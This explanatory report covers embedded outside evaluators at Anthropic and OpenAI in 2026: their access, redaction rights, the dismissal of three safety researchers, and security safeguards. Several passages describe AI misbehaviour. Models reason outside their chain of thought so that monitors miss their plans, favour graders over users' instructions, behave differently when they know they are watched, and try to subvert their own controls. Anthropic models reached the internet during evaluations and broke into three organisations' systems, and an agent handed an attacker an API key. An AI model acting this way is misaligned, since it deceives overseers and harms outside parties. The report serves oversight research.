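The agreement with METR came on 15 October, after talks in which Anthropic had reportedly sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Anthropic therefore lets evaluators see this material and publish their evidence and conclusions.

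Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Neither UA.News nor the fuller Reuters report on NDTV mentions a guarantee of privacy.

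METR has the deepest access in a system of three tiers that Anthropic is still developing. The table follows Reuters' description.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly scoped investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Without approval; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can dispute publicly | None named by Reuters |
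| Third | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic said that after this review it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. It described its other partnerships, including one with Faculty, as at an early stage, with more limited rights than METR's. Anthropic is also in early discussions with Hugging Face.

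Anthropic describes the approval requirement as temporary. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, it told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. A new evaluator may well misread a result, but Anthropic could correct the mistake before publication with only a right to comment. A right of approval also lets the company hold back a correct but embarrassing conclusion, and an evaluator hoping for deeper access has a reason not to write one.

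Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to the same Reuters report. METR's terms come close to meeting this standard, but SecureBio's do not.

### What METR cannot see or publish

The METR team cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Architecture means the design of a model, including the kinds of components it contains and how they connect. But *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic may share architecture details after internal approval if the stakes justify it.

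Anthropic can also restrict what METR publishes on the same three subjects. It cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrowly defined categories. A Reuters report on CNA gives customer data, privileged information and "certain model architecture details" as examples. METR should rarely see such material, but the publication limit still matters because internal documents and conversations with staff may reveal some of it.

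METR can publicly describe what kind of information Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal the information itself. It had done something similar in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text, and METR assessed the redactions against four criteria. It also tried to mark where its conclusions depended on evidence that readers could not see.

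### Whether access begins before internal use

METR's new access is not tied to a model's release, so the six evaluators can study how Anthropic uses models it never intends to sell, such as Model 2, an unreleased model that staff used heavily for coding. They are also better placed than a visiting evaluator to follow a model as the company changes it.

It is less clear whether METR will see a model before Anthropic's staff start using it. Neither Reuters nor UA.News reports a rule giving METR access to models at a particular stage. Amodei's reference to training pipelines and Anthropic's statement in September that embedded evaluators can "watch models take shape in training" both suggest early access. But these are general descriptions of the evaluators' role and do not oblige Anthropic to show METR each new model before internal use.

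The comparison with Anthropic's risk teams is a better clue to when METR will see new models. An embedded evaluator with similar access could have watched the day of checks that Anthropic's specialists ran on Mythos Preview before staff could use it. If METR's access matches the risk teams' in timing as well as scope, it will see the next such model before most employees do. However, METR would have no power to delay internal use, and Anthropic could still start using the model before METR finished its own tests.

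Anthropic could remove the doubt by promising to notify METR before giving a new model to staff, and by letting METR publish the dates.

### A finding that depends on the model's architecture

To illustrate the terms, suppose METR finds that a new internal model does part of its reasoning outside its chain of thought. Monitors that read the chain of thought would miss some of the model's plans. METR has test results in which the model acts on plans it never wrote down, but the full explanation lies in one component of the model's architecture.

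METR would first need to learn about that component. It could ask Anthropic to share the design, and Anthropic would decide whether the stakes justified doing so. If Anthropic refused, METR could still publish its test results and say that it could not examine their cause. METR told Reuters that its report would openly describe "the scope, access, and other limitations" of its work.

If Anthropic did share the design, METR could use it to confirm the explanation. Anthropic could not veto the conclusion that its monitors miss some of the model's planning, but it could make METR remove the description of the component. METR could then tell readers that Anthropic had removed architecture details, and say whether it agreed with the decision. Readers would learn of the problem and how serious METR thought it was, but they would have to trust METR on part of the evidence.

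The terms are hardest to apply when a finding reveals something about the model's design. Competitors could learn from the sentence "this model reasons outside its written text" that Anthropic had departed from the usual architecture. Anthropic might call that an architecture detail, which it can redact, while METR might call it a finding about risk, which Anthropic cannot veto. Neither Reuters nor UA.News mentions an arbitrator for such disputes. Unless the contract provides for one, the redaction would probably stand, and METR could only tell the public that it objected.

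Even this would improve on the terms of the summer review of OpenAI's monitoring, in which the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. SecureBio would be in a weaker position than METR, because Anthropic could decline to approve its report. The outcome also depends on how much Anthropic cares about METR's objections. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, so it has some reason to avoid a public accusation that it hid a safety problem. But it would also have a strong reason to keep a profitable design secret.

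### Bank examiners and their limits

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside large banks. The comparison explains well why evaluators need to stay. Examiners who work in a bank every day can learn how it operates and notice changes a visitor would miss.

But bank examiners work for the government. An American bank has some say in which agency supervises it, because that depends on its type of charter, but it cannot refuse supervision or send the examiners away. Anthropic chose METR and made the arrangement voluntarily. The comparison also understates one of METR's advantages, since American bank examiners generally keep their findings about individual banks confidential. Boero reports that Anthropic concedes the comparison is imperfect.

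Some security specialists doubt that the team is large enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks, by comparison, have teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Krell expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some risks unexamined. Still, he called the agreement a real step, and said the test would be whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

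The team is large by the standards of earlier on-site work, though Krell is right that six people cannot review everything. If all six work full-time at Anthropic, they will put in 30 person-days a week. The three on-site reviews earlier in 2026 together took at most 65 person-days, so the new team would pass that total in its third week. It will also have time to check later whether Anthropic has fixed a problem.

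Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatable tests would also help with Krell's problem, because evaluators could run them on each new model without starting again.

Critics also question whether evaluators can be independent of the company they assess. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that some compare the position of private evaluators with conflicts of interest in accounting, and argue that only state regulation would solve the problem. METR avoids the most obvious conflict by taking no payment for its assessments. It depends on donations and public funding, and in August it announced on its website that it had raised commitments of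 around $71 million in six months. METR acknowledges in *Featured Research* that AI companies do supply it with access and with tokens, the units in which they meter use of their models.

Evaluators can become dependent on the access that labs give them. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR's record suggests that this pressure has not stopped it from criticizing Anthropic. In May, while working closely with the company, METR (2026) argued publicly that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It said that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

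Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, praised the original promise as an excellent commitment but thinks the companies have already retreated from it. He wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that it "has not entirely survived contact with reality", because companies have intellectual property to protect. The exclusion of architecture partly supports his point. However, Amodei promised "employee-like" access, and ordinary employees at a company like Anthropic may not see every detail of a model's design either.

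A law could address the weakness in the comparison with banks by preventing a company from ending evaluators' access when it disliked a finding. By November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) had proposed federal legislation based on five principles, one of which was embedded evaluators, that would leave states free to go further in most areas. The effect of a legal requirement would depend on who appointed the evaluators and who settled disputes over redactions.

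### What METR has published since

METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report soon after the agreement. The first, on 20 October, covered misalignment in high-stakes situations, and the second, on 5 November, covered automated research. METR does not label either as the work of the embedded team. Both continue a series of reviews that began in October 2025. The first appeared only five days after Anthropic announced the agreement, so METR had probably done most of the work on it before the announcement.

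METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed Anthropic's researchers, apparently for its November review. If so, METR was able to consider models that finished training as late as October, although it was reviewing a report from August. Its May review covered models only up to Opus 4.6.

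## OpenAI's four outside assessors, November 2026

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Anthropic's commitment by pledging that OpenAI would also give embedded evaluators employee-like access, according to Mowshowitz. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations to do the work: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave.

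OpenAI gives each assessor a question and material suited to it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. Assessors don't automatically get all of these, because the selection depends on "what each evaluation needs".

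This goes further than the principles OpenAI published a year earlier. OpenAI then described outside assessments as a way to validate its safety claims, protect against blind spots and make risks more transparent, but by default it gave testers models that it planned to release. The new assessments begin with "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use", according to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. An assessor can now examine a model that is never released, although it may not be able to tell the public what it found.

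California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, and ITPro reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI said the assessments supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which it had accepted independent assessments of its safety controls. It did not mention Altman's pledge, which Mowshowitz took as a sign that the company was backing away from it. The terms of OpenAI's agreements with the assessors are better evidence of whether it was.

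### Apollo Research: do models subvert their controls?

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. If all six work full-time, they will spend about 500 person-days there, several times the total for the year's three earlier on-site reviews. The team will investigate whether models try to "subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms". Alignment mechanisms are mainly the training developers use to try to give a model the goals they intend. Control mechanisms are the monitors, permissions and sandboxes that limit the damage if that training fails. A model could affect its successors because OpenAI uses its models to help build the next ones.

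OpenAI has set out four claims for Apollo to assess: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong evaluations and red-teaming do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI wants the assessments to complement its safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that an activity is acceptably safe. Precise claims help an outsider because a single clear counterexample would disprove any of the first three, though confirming them is much harder.

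The claim about training concerns reinforcement learning, in which a developer has a model attempt many tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. If the model can score better by deceiving the program that grades it or by switching off a check, training will strengthen that behaviour although nobody wanted it. Apollo will receive training data, checkpoints, and records of the changes OpenAI made during training, so it can look for tasks that rewarded such behaviour and see whether it grew from one checkpoint to the next.

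Apollo has reason to look closely because its earlier work with OpenAI showed that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. A model that aims for high scores may work around any control that keeps it from scoring well, even if it isn't trying to subvert its controls.

Apollo Research also found, in work with OpenAI, that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated and overseen. Apollo can partly make up for this by studying what models did in ordinary use, when they had less reason to expect a test.

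For that, Apollo needs records of real work inside OpenAI. The company will provide the behaviour its monitors flagged, but Apollo would also need a sample of everything else to find what the monitors missed. Even a large sample could miss rare events. If Apollo examined 100,000 randomly chosen sessions, recognised every attempt at subversion and found none, it could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 sessions contained an attempt. Across ten million sessions, that could still mean 300 attempts.

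The claim about detectability affects how far readers can rely on the others. If a model can plan without writing its plans down, the absence of suspicious reasoning in its chain of thought is weak evidence of good behaviour. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and a second on evaluations, internal use and detectability. Readers of the first may therefore have to judge evidence from models' written reasoning before they know how far Apollo trusts it.

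Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also limits Apollo's access to agreed models, periods and questions. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It has promised not to withhold anything simply because it is unfavourable, but outsiders will find that hard to check. Apollo cannot easily judge why OpenAI withheld a document it has not seen, and many of the most relevant documents about training will contain intellectual property.

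Apollo's main protection is its right to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". Each report will list the questions Apollo could not assess. If OpenAI removes evidence from a report, Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

### What staff tell the assessors

Apollo can speak only with employees OpenAI selects, and it must send follow-up questions about confidential information through the company. It cannot publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

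Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the monitor for a training run was down for two weeks. Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this in a formal attestation, or look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it found. If OpenAI declined and the records fell outside the agreed period, Apollo could say that OpenAI had refused an attestation but could not report the fault. Readers would have to guess how serious the missing information was.

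The rule has some merit. One employee may misremember an event or know only part of it, and financial auditors also look for evidence beyond what staff tell them. A formal attestation puts the company on record, so a false one would be more damaging than an engineer's mistaken remark. An attestation might also protect employees, who would not have to be the only source for an awkward fact.

But an attestation is still a claim by the company, like the statements about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that METR had not verified. Independent proof is stronger evidence, but Apollo can obtain it only from the records that OpenAI lets it see. OpenAI also decides who speaks to Apollo, handles the sensitive follow-up questions, and chooses whether to confirm the answers.

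### METR: one large training run

METR plans two assessments. In the first, it will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI will let it sample checkpoints, transcripts from training and evaluation, and the monitoring records for that run. METR can set its own priorities within these limits and run its own experiments to draw out bad behaviour, which it could not do in the Hugging Face investigation.

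Mother Jones reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be "less expansive" than METR's October proposal for such assessments. METR had written that independent investigators would ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools. Those tools would help METR explain a failure as well as find it.

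A finding about the largest run may not hold for other runs, particularly smaller ones that OpenAI supervises less closely. The largest run is still a sensible place to start, because more training of this kind gives a model more chances to learn bad habits.

The second assessment would repeat the summer's review of OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI and METR have reached only a preliminary agreement on it, and Infobae reports that they were still discussing its scope. It could be a valuable chance to confirm the fixes that OpenAI reported after the first review.

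### Transluce: are OpenAI's own tests good enough?

Transluce will examine the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training, particularly how well they detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task's scoring). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms more fully than anything the other three have published about theirs. Starting in early December, Transluce's staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the raw chain of thought, selected internal tests, safety case documents and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. They can also run some of their own tests.

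OpenAI decides on any request for further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI must approve individual Transluce staff members and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to two restrictions. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, though Transluce can say publicly if these meaningfully affected its conclusions. The restriction that matters more for internal use is that Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, so everything it tells the public will be about released models.

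If OpenAI's tests missed deception in an internal-only model, for example, Transluce could not publish that result, however serious. It could publish the weakness only if it found the same one in a released model. This may work for flaws in the tests themselves, which would probably show up in several models, but it fails when the behaviour is new and appears only in the most advanced model.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the full, unredacted report. It will therefore learn things about internal models that the public will not. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the committee. It can also approach the committee directly.

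Transluce intends to do a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, but has not settled the details. Infobae reports that Transluce also plans to study how OpenAI uses the results of these tests when deciding whether a model is ready for release. That would be important because a company can run excellent tests and still disregard the results.

### Goodfire: findings mainly for OpenAI

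Goodfire's researchers specialise in interpretability, the study of models' internals. They will use the company's own software to watch training runs, trace the causes of unwanted behaviour and help correct it. They are likely to see more of what happens inside OpenAI's models than the other assessors, who work mainly from behaviour and records.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Refusing an offer of that size suggests some independence, but Goodfire's job is to help OpenAI improve its models, which is different from checking the company's claims on the public's behalf. OpenAI has protocols for disclosing conflicts of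 interest and for cooling-off periods, which matter when a company may try to buy its assessor.

### Whether this is employee-like access

Transluce writes that its access in its pilot is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. NPR also reported that OpenAI restricts assessors to approved lists of employees and gives them no access to internal messaging. Messages often record what staff thought when a problem appeared, before anyone wrote an official account. Without them, an assessor has to reconstruct a decision from documents and the memories of people OpenAI has selected.

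Mother Jones criticised OpenAI for setting different terms for each assessor and argued that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say on much of its scope. The first point is weaker than the second, because different questions need different material. Goodfire needs access to models' internals, while Transluce mainly needs the tests and their results. Mowshowitz welcomed the four choices as credible and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to make them, but concluded that the agreements did not meet Altman's commitment. He also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

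OpenAI replies that no industry standard exists for this kind of assessment and that access will deepen. The agreements give some support to the second claim, as Transluce expects broader access in 2027 and OpenAI describes the whole programme as a first phase. A cautious start is also reasonable for a company that has never had so many outsiders working on its systems at once.

The lack of a standard is a less convincing excuse. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work, and Transluce will use it to document its own conditions. The industry has not agreed on how much access embedded assessors should have, but Altman's pledge set its own measure, which was the access that OpenAI's employees have. Anthropic gave METR something close to this in October without an industry standard.

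### The dismissal of three safety researchers

The rules on staff conversations mattered more because of a dispute that began about six weeks before the announcement, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

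Korbak wrote on 8 October that OpenAI had told him in person it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. He said the company had given no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that the industry was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, and he denied it. Wang warned remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

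OpenAI gave its account the following day. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement from research leaders, who wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They said the breach went beyond what the three had described, the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and the company had never dismissed anyone for doing so. They declined to give details because they generally keep employment matters private.

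The two sides agree more than their statements suggest, since both accounts involve contact with outsiders. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company had parted with the three for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers broke the rules and whether OpenAI used the contact as a pretext, and neither has published evidence that would settle this. OpenAI may have had grounds that it cannot properly disclose, but outsiders cannot check the accusation while the company declines to describe it.

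Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they make it harder for assessors to learn from staff. An employee who knows that colleagues lost their jobs after working with METR will probably say less to the next evaluator, even in an approved conversation. If OpenAI told employees in writing which subjects they could discuss with Apollo, they would have better protection than Korbak, who says he never learned what he had done wrong. But such rules would also discourage employees from volunteering information that Apollo had not thought to ask about, which may be the most useful information an embedded team can get.

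Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. According to Financial Express, OpenAI said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. METR was among the four it announced in November, which counts against the strongest version of his fear, although METR's first assessment is narrower than the one METR had proposed. OpenAI also agreed with the researchers that preserving the ability to monitor advanced models needs an industry-wide commitment. Apollo's work on whether subversive reasoning would be detectable will test how much of that ability remains.

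### OpenAI's terms beside Anthropic's

The table compares the November agreements with the terms METR has at Anthropic, which are the most generous Anthropic offers.

| Term | OpenAI's assessors | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A set question for each assessor; for METR, one training run to begin with | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices |
| Duration | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce | Ongoing |
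| Team | Six people for Apollo; OpenAI approves Transluce's staff | Six people |
| Material | Selected models, checkpoints, data and records; OpenAI can withhold some from Apollo for security, technical or intellectual property reasons | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture |
| Conversations with staff | OpenAI selects the employees who speak to Apollo; Apollo can publish what they say only with formal attestation or independent proof | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues |
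| Redactions | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion | Anthropic can require removal of information in narrowly defined categories |
| Evaluator's right to object | Apollo and Transluce can explain how redactions affect their conclusions | METR can describe the kind of information removed and say whether the removal was justified |
| Findings on internal-only models | Transluce cannot publish them | METR can publish findings about risk, subject to redactions |
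| Main reader | The public for Apollo; the public and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee for Transluce; OpenAI's researchers for Goodfire | The public |

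## Security or commercial secrecy: testing the explanations

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Anthropic says that some of what it keeps from the public could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The companies rarely say which reason applies to a particular refusal, so outsiders have to infer it from what they do share.

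Companies may also have reasons they mention less often. Outside reviews can produce material for a lawsuit or a damaging news story. They take staff time, often close to a launch, and few organisations are qualified to do them. No American law requires a company to let anyone test a model it uses only internally. Several of these reasons could apply at once, but they would lead a company to withhold different things from different people.

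| Possible reason | What the company would hold back | Whom it would restrict most | When it would relax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of models or credentials | Model weights, keys to unreleased models, details of defences | Evaluators with weak security, and anyone connecting over the internet | When evaluators work on its premises and devices |
| Trade secrets and product plans | Architecture, training methods, computing power, launch dates | Rivals, evaluators who also work for rivals, and the public | When the product is out or rivals have caught up |
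| Legal and reputational exposure | Incidents, internal messages, unflattering findings | Regulators, people who might sue, journalists | When the facts are already public |
| Staff time and schedule | Nothing in particular, but access would be brief | New evaluators, who need the most help | Between launches |
| Too few evaluators | Nothing; some offers of access would go unused | Nobody | When evaluators hire more people |
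| No legal duty | Whatever it prefers to keep | Whomever it prefers to exclude | When a law or public pressure makes refusal costly |

Companies decide what to share because they have no legal duty to disclose, but that alone does not explain why a company shares one thing and withholds another.

### How thieves could exploit outside access

An evaluator who tests a model remotely needs a credential, usually an API key, which works like a password that a program sends with each request. Charnock and colleagues note in their GovAI paper on embedded assessments that stolen credentials are among the most common ways attackers break into organisations, and that leaked keys can keep working for months. A thief with a key for ordinary queries could use the model, perhaps without its safeguards. Interfaces that expose a model's internals or allow further training carry greater risks, because an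 attacker might use them to steal the weights, remove safety controls or insert a backdoor.

Attackers have already targeted an evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed in August that it had suffered two security incidents that year. In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the application disabled its login check, which left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker got an API key by asking one of the agents for it, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The key worked only on public models. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own tests use so much computing that heavy traffic looked normal.

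In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to help probe its public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up their passwords. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query a database that contained some output from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found and reported this. METR found no evidence that the hackers had exploited the flaw or reached any non-public data.

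Both incidents, which METR considered near misses, show that a company has good reason to hesitate before sending a small nonprofit a key to its newest model. METR had already taken precautions. In February, METR (2026) described six levels of confidentiality, under which only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they use a codename for it. After the incidents, METR hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones.

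Testing with outside partners can also endanger people who aren't involved. In July, Anthropic discovered that during cybersecurity evaluations involving a partner, Irregular, its models had reached the internet and broken into three organisations' systems. Anthropic states that these evaluations ran on separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data, but this separation did not protect the three organisations.

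### What changes when evaluators work on the premises

Charnock and colleagues argue that a company can give deeper access more safely in its own offices. Evaluators can use company-managed devices, staff can escort them, and sensitive records can stay in a secure room. The company doesn't have to send a credential across the internet, and hackers who broke into the evaluator's network would find much less.

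However, working on site makes trade secrets harder to protect. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators may overhear conversations or notice systems outside the scope of their review. Employees may also tell them things that they would not put in writing. A company would therefore want evaluators in its offices if it mainly feared hackers, but would prefer that they connect through an API if it mainly feared rivals.

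Until 2026, companies nearly always chose the API. That choice fits a fear of rivals better than a fear of hackers. But an API is also cheaper, and nobody had yet shown that on-site reviews of this kind were practical.

The Hugging Face investigation provides another test. If remote security were the main obstacle, METR should have had more access in OpenAI's offices than it had over the internet. METR could read transcripts there but could not query the model, which it had been able to do in its remote evaluation in June. OpenAI may have had a good reason not to run models that had just attacked another company, but that reason could not have been the risk of a stolen key.

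### Safeguards from banks, nuclear sites and patent cases

Other industries have long had to let inspectors see valuable secrets, and Charnock and colleagues collect many of the rules for doing so. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank on site, the bank must provide secure offices and individual workstations in a lockable room, and inspectors get read-only access to the relevant systems. Outside members of the inspection team sign individual confidentiality agreements. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait one year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised.

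Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, who check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, face tighter limits. They may visit only agreed "strategic points" within declared facilities, and the country's representatives may accompany them. Each inspector also needs the country's consent, a rule meant partly to protect industrial secrets.

Patent lawsuits sometimes require one company to show its source code to a competitor's side. Under the rules of a federal court in northern California, the reviewers read the code on secured computers at the offices of the owner's lawyers. They cannot take copies away, and the owner's side logs every inspection. Organisations that let researchers study sensitive health data also screen the results before releasing them.

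Together, these measures resolve most of the security objection. An evaluator who works on the company's computer has no key to lose, and logs would help the company detect unusual activity. The companies have already adopted some of these measures. METR's team at Anthropic uses Anthropic's hardware, and OpenAI's visitors last summer used devices that never left the building.

Some of the measures would need adapting. Read-only access suits someone checking a bank's loans, but the METR researcher who tested Anthropic's monitors had to attack them, and an evaluator studying a model has to run it. Nuclear inspectors can work from agreed points because they know what material they are looking for, whereas AI evaluators often don't know in advance where a problem will appear. Evaluators with more than a thousand long transcripts to read would also get little use from a locked room unless it had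 enough computing power to analyse them.

None of these rules can make evaluators forget what they have learned. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note that evaluators who review several companies could pass on know-how without meaning to. Cooling-off periods can reduce this risk, though they mostly restrict new jobs and do little when one organisation evaluates rival companies at the same time. But a company's own employees know far more, and the GovAI paper observes that they may be able to move directly to a competitor. With strong enough restrictions, evaluators could pose less risk than employees do.

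The comparisons are less helpful on publication. Bank examiners generally keep their findings confidential, and in a patent case a judge can decide what becomes public. But AI evaluators want to publish their findings, and under the October and November agreements the company decides what they must remove.

### Evidence that companies are protecting trade secrets

The dispute over publication provides the most direct evidence about motives. On 13 October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared findings might reveal trade secrets. Reuters cited two unnamed people familiar with the discussions.

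According to the Reuters story, which The Indian Express also ran, the companies worried that evaluators working in their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. One of the two people said the protective measures under discussion were to have lab employees observe evaluators and to bar an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. An observer could deter a spy as well as a careless consultant, but a ban on working for two labs does little to stop hackers and makes sense mainly as protection against competitors. METR has since agreed to work with both companies, so they either dropped the ban or applied it only to individuals.

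Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of the Reuters report. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Both companies could still have substantial control under these terms, since Anthropic kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators and OpenAI could still redact reports. Reuters had also seen a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent.

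In OpenAI's contract excerpt for outside testers, only trade secrets stay confidential after two years. This also suggests that protecting trade secrets is the company's priority. A company mainly worried about dangerous information would probably keep that information confidential for longer instead, although some security details might also count as trade secrets.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that in November Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR could still state its broadest conclusions and publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. For this assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, a broader right than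 it has over the work of METR's embedded team.

Anthropic said it redacted "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so the redactions were about competitors and had little to do with hackers. Anthropic had already let METR read the material, so it must have trusted METR to keep it safe.

### Secrets that matter to both thieves and rivals

Architecture is the clearest example of information that both competitors and attackers would want. A competitor could copy an efficient design. A thief who had stolen a model's weights would need the architecture to run the model, and design details could also help an attacker reconstruct some of the parameters. Anthropic's refusal to show METR the architecture therefore fits either explanation. The agreement's other two exclusions are easier to explain. Customer data raises privacy questions, and a company that shares legally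 privileged documents with outsiders may lose the right to keep them out of court.

In comments to an American government agency, Anthropic (2023) similarly asked for auditors who could protect valuable intellectual property because its theft could threaten national security. In the same list, it asked for light assessments that would not undermine American competitiveness. When a model is both a product and a potential weapon, a company can describe nearly any secret about it as a security matter.

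In August, the evaluator METR described its rules for four categories of data, ranked by sensitivity. The top category includes architecture, training processes, release dates and internal incidents. Keys to non-public models are one level below. METR may have ranked them this way because the companies worry most about their business secrets. But the ranking also makes sense for security, because a company can cancel a stolen key but cannot recall a leaked secret.

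Anthropic's explanation in November is even harder to classify. According to ETV Bharat, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He said that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

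The second reason is a real safety argument. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues also warn that if a company reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal AI research, competitors may feel forced to do the same. The argument is also consistent with Dario Amodei's public call for the industry to slow down. But it has no obvious limit, because almost any successful research method could speed up a rival. Secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, which the company would want to keep even if it did not believe the safety argument.

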